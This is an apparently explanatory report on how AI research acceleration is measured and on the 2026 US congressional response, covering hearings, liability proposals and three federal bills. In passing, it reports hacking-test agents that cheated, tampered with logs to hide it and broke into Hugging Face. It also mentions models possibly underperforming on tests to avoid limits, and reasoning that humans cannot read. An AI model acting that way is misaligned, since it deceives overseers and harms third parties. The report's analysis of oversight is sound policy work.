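*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. It uses eight open-ended tasks like those at leading AI companies. The model decides what to try and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours in total. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's "taste".

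The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably beat the experts, but the margin is uncertain. Since December 2025 this measure has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. However, the models' final scores, which don't account for how much compute they used, still double only every 14.6 months, so progress on that measure hasn't sped up.

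Choosing which problem to work on seems harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which their preferences were strong. Another human researcher would agree with their choices about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

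### Why the results disagree

These results can be consistent, because a company can double its pace without an AI that has good ideas of its own. If people choose the directions and AI does the programming, runs the experiments and reads the results, the same people can try many more ideas. The Anthropic estimate covers the whole company, including its people, whereas TASTE and METR's judgement tasks test models on their own.

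The studies also used different models. METR's assessment included unreleased ones, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The TASTE result for Fable 5 dates from August, so it doesn't show how well newer models judge proposals.

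A third reason is that tests with clear answers are easier to build and train for. METR's speedup estimate comes largely from such tests, so it may exaggerate progress on messy work. If judgement were the bottleneck, research would speed up for a while and then level off until AI improved at judgement too. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

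The choice of measurement largely determines when a limit applies. A rule triggered when AI could fully replace human researchers would not have applied by November 2026, but one triggered when research went twice as fast might have. The second is probably safer, since METR warned in its May review that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it. A cautious government could use both, requiring reporting and audits at the lower threshold and capping compute before the higher one.

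### Finding out too late

Any trigger is weak because the company it would restrict holds most of the evidence. METR's researchers could state their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave Congress and the public to take the 80% figure on trust. No law requires companies to estimate their speedup, and METR could do its assessment only because Anthropic invited it.

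Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers can miss without access to the private version. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

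AIs could also distort the measurements. Kokotajlo told the Senate that they increasingly recognise tests, and a model could deliberately do badly to avoid triggering a limit. A company-wide speedup is harder to hide, because the model would have to be less useful in its daily work for months. But evaluators increasingly use AI to analyse their data. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

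Even honest measurements take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would cover more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace.

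A government could allow for this delay by setting thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous. It also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so a regulator who had to prove that Anthropic had crossed it would probably fail. The limit would already apply if Anthropic had to prove that it hadn't.

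## How have lawmakers and officials responded?

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. Part of the problem, he said, was that China might not pause, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

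In this answer, Vance took a loss of control seriously enough to discuss it, but he didn't endorse a pause or any of the authors' other ideas. Officials who read AI 2027 don't necessarily share its worries, and those who do may not support what the authors propose.

One reader thought the scenario had failed, since Vice President Vance still thought America might lose the race if it paused. Another found it remarkable that he would consider a pause at all, because Washington had been preoccupied with beating China for over a decade. The more generous reading seems fairer, although Douthat raised the idea of a pause, not Vance. The authors had no detailed answer to Vance's question about China at that point. Plan A, which describes how each country could check that the other had slowed down, came out 14 months later.

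The White House was slow to change its approach. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier AIs. Until then, he writes, the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. The delay suggests that reading AI 2027 was not enough to change policy, though outsiders don't know what Vance argued in private.

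### The alarm of September 2026

Many more politicians started voicing the authors' main fears in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon and two Anthropic research leads warned that AI could kill everyone. Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Solender traces the alarm to the Anthropic warnings and doesn't mention AI 2027.

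The members agreed much less about what to do. Representative Ted Lieu was already promoting a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Their bill would go further than Plan A, which lets AIs keep improving under a limit that rises over time. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted prudent policymaking that would still let AI flourish.

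Sanders also arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), the planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, two scientists known for warning about AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders in a letter for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The AI 2027 authors have made similar requests, but the coalition based its requests on the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts.

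Congressional leaders did much less. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with AI companies. The House had only four days left in session before a six-week recess for the elections. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor.

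Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the most likely way to pass a law that year. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

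### The White House and the companies

President Trump and many Republicans in Congress opposed heavy regulation because they wanted to stay ahead of China. On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where several companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes controls and audits they should introduce, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

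The administration had been much tougher in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach" and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models.

The government has already shown that it can get a model withdrawn, which many of the proposed oversight bodies could not do. But nobody had published a standard that Anthropic could have met to avoid the order, and the order didn't necessarily stop Anthropic from using the models for its own research.

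The White House's "SI Force" gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This resembles the AI 2027 authors' proposals for outside auditing, although auditors have a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them.

Hawley distrusted the companies more than his party's leaders did. He complained that executives admitted their products were out of control, then denied responsibility, asked for an exemption from antitrust law and tried to write the regulations themselves. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he rejected both the exemption and industry-written regulations.

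An October leak gave some support to his suspicion. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill that was much weaker than one already before the House and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law. The AI 2027 authors face the same suspicion when they recommend a slowdown that company leaders also say they want. This is one reason Kokotajlo judges the companies by whether their research measurably slows.

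### The hearing of 30 September

Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee whose main responsibilities are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley chairs it, and Andy Kim of New Jersey is its senior Democrat. Hawley had already opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and sent Sam Altman 16 questions. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

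Chris Painter, METR's president, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a hacking test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

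Kokotajlo told the senators that companies with automated research would have swarms of AIs hundreds of times larger. People now manage AIs roughly as they would employees, but he forecast that they would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs and would depend on those AIs to explain what was going on. He gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, an estimate that predates his team's November update.

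He wanted a cut in research compute. He also wanted Congress to require companies to give third parties incident logs, figures on how much compute goes to alignment and control research, and information that helps measure and predict AI progress.

Members of both parties saw a need for more information. Kim worried that companies might never report many incidents and said Congress couldn't rely on voluntary commitments. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency, incident reporting and information sharing.

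The proposal to slow down met more resistance. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted better safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was also concerned that America would put itself at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Vance had raised the same issue 16 months earlier. Kokotajlo argued, as the August paper had, that slower American research would slow China too.

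Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, found it hard to believe that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He has a point, but China could tightly control agents in public use while its companies advanced their research quickly. His argument is a better reason to expect China to agree to rules about agents than to expect it to accept a limit on research.

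Gallego also asked how long it would be before AIs communicated in a way people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," replied Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception. A year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and couldn't be fully understood. Unreadable reasoning is one of the main worries in AI 2027, where it doesn't appear until March 2027, although the reasoning Hobbhahn described was still much easier to read than that of the scenario's Agent-3.

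### Liability

Hawley's preferred remedy was to make companies pay for the damage their AIs cause. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy had just announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to companies whose agents break into computers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the bill's introduction on 1 October.

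Recklessness can be hard to prove because a victim usually has to show that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. After the Hugging Face attack, a lawyer might point to the alert that OpenAI's staff had received two weeks earlier. OpenAI could answer that it had investigated the alert and made an honest mistake.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't need to prove fault. This rule would probably not help Hugging Face, but Ohm also suggested letting victims of AI hacking sue under the federal computer crime law. He warned that criminal charges may fail because many statutes require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI acted on its own.

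According to a viewer who commented on Kokotajlo's blog post, Kokotajlo testified that liability was necessary but insufficient. The viewer's reasons were that companies have an enormous financial incentive to reach AGI first and that penalties come long after the harm. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's earlier exercise, in which a liability law made no difference to OpenBrain. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets.

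Liability would be more useful for accidents that companies and courts survive, such as the bank and hospital failures that Hawley mentioned. Lawsuits might also reveal information. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If a judge lets the case proceed, the group could demand internal documents about the attack, possibly including some that METR never saw.

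### Three federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table adds the AI 2027 authors' proposals to Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three.

| | AI 2027 authors | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
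|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public reports on internal models, safety cases and research speedups | Risk frameworks, incident reports and documents describing each model, in the July version | Evidence for the regulator, which must approve each release | Safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for reporting dangers | Some protection in an earlier draft | None reported | None reported |
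| Evaluators inside companies | Outside researchers and auditors with access to internal models | Independent organisations evaluate models | Independent organisations evaluate models | Government evaluators work inside companies |
| Power to block a model | No further development if the safety case is too weak | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Limits on the speed of progress | Caps on research compute, among other options | None directly | None directly | The government could require limits |
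| Status | Proposals only | Introduced in July; later revised by one sponsor without a Republican partner | Introduced, with no Republican sponsor | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics attacked for overriding state laws. The July bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte hasn't joined it. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

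Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The Act would give companies a regular procedure in place of the improvised orders they now face. But a company might not need a licence for a model it never released, such as Agent-2, which OpenBrain kept to itself in AI 2027.

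The SAFE AI Act would apply to Agent-2, because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if a model caused unintended harm to third parties. Jacobs calls the bill a floor that states may build on (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

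The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of progress. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to development. Compute is an input, so CAISI could presumably impose something like Kokotajlo's 10% cap. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated research. But the draft doesn't oblige CAISI to use these powers, and a cautious or underfunded agency might never do so.

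Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, CAISI's limits couldn't apply until September 2028, probably after the AI 2027 authors expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. These powers would help if somebody noticed a dangerous model in time, but they are a poor substitute for a routine limit on research.

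None of the three bills seems to do much for whistleblowers. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included some protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, but Hashim and colleagues mention none in the current bills. Congress could still pass Senator Grassley's separate whistleblower bill.

All three proposals will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

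### How much influence did AI 2027 have?

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people have read the scenario, but Kokotajlo seems to have expected less interest from policymakers. When Plan A came out in July 2026, he told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

Others were the first to back many of the ideas that Congress is now considering. In September 2024, former employees of AI companies testified at a Senate hearing on insiders' views of AI (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In March 2025, shortly before AI 2027 came out, a RAND vice president asked senators to imagine a company that could produce a million programmers as good as the top 1% of people. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), describes much the same possibility as AI 2027's superhuman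 coder.

The idea of licensing is even older. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported it around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. The European Union was already changing its AI Act to cover general-purpose models by then, so AI 2027 can't have influenced those rules.

Hawley's interest in liability and testing also goes back at least a year before the hearing. In September 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to let people sue over harmful AI products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The same week, he and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss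 of control. Blumenthal urged support for it at the hearing. Both bills came after AI 2027, so the scenario could have influenced them, but other people were also recommending such measures.

Events probably explain more of the change in 2026. Bullock attributes the shift in Washington to Mythos. Reuters (2026) reported that in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure about its rogue agents, lawmakers proposed a kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* links Hawley's investigation to the attack and the warnings from Anthropic's staff. When Beyer presented the SAFE AI Act outline, he cited recent incidents and a growing number of expert warnings as reasons for urgency.

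The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the long draft it came from was already public in June. The incident may have made the bill more popular or hurried its introduction, but it can't have inspired most of its contents.

AI 2027 may also have had a less direct influence. People who had read about Agent-4 might have been quicker to see the Hugging Face attack as a warning about future AIs rather than an ordinary security failure. This is plausible but hard to test, because many AI researchers had worried about such behaviour for years before the scenario was published.

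The clearest documented link to legislation is Senator Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill on publishing model specifications. The AI Futures Project advised on the draft. This shows the influence of the group's advice rather than of the AI 2027 scenario, though the scenario may be why Lummis's office wanted the advice.

Better evidence of a causal link would have to separate the authors from everyone else who was warning Congress. A few kinds would be useful:

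- An early draft of a bill might contain an idea that is specific to the authors, such as a rule that companies may automate research only with models at least nine months old. A general demand for audits or transparency would show very little.
- A lawmaker might have changed position between April 2025 and April 2026, after reading the scenario but before Mythos. Dated notes or emails would be better evidence than memories, since people now have good reason to say they saw the danger early.
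- Offices that met the authors might have gone on to support stricter bills than similar offices that didn't. Researchers would need to allow for the fact that worried lawmakers are more likely to accept such a meeting.

The SAFE AI Act would be a good case for studying whether Kokotajlo's recommendations influenced lawmakers. Its limit on inputs appeared about two months after he asked senators to restrict research compute, but by then more than a thousand AI company employees had asked for ways to slow down, and Amodei had called for speed limits. Beyer says he and his colleagues are still taking advice from experts and safety leaders. If they published that advice with each draft, outsiders could check who first suggested the limit.
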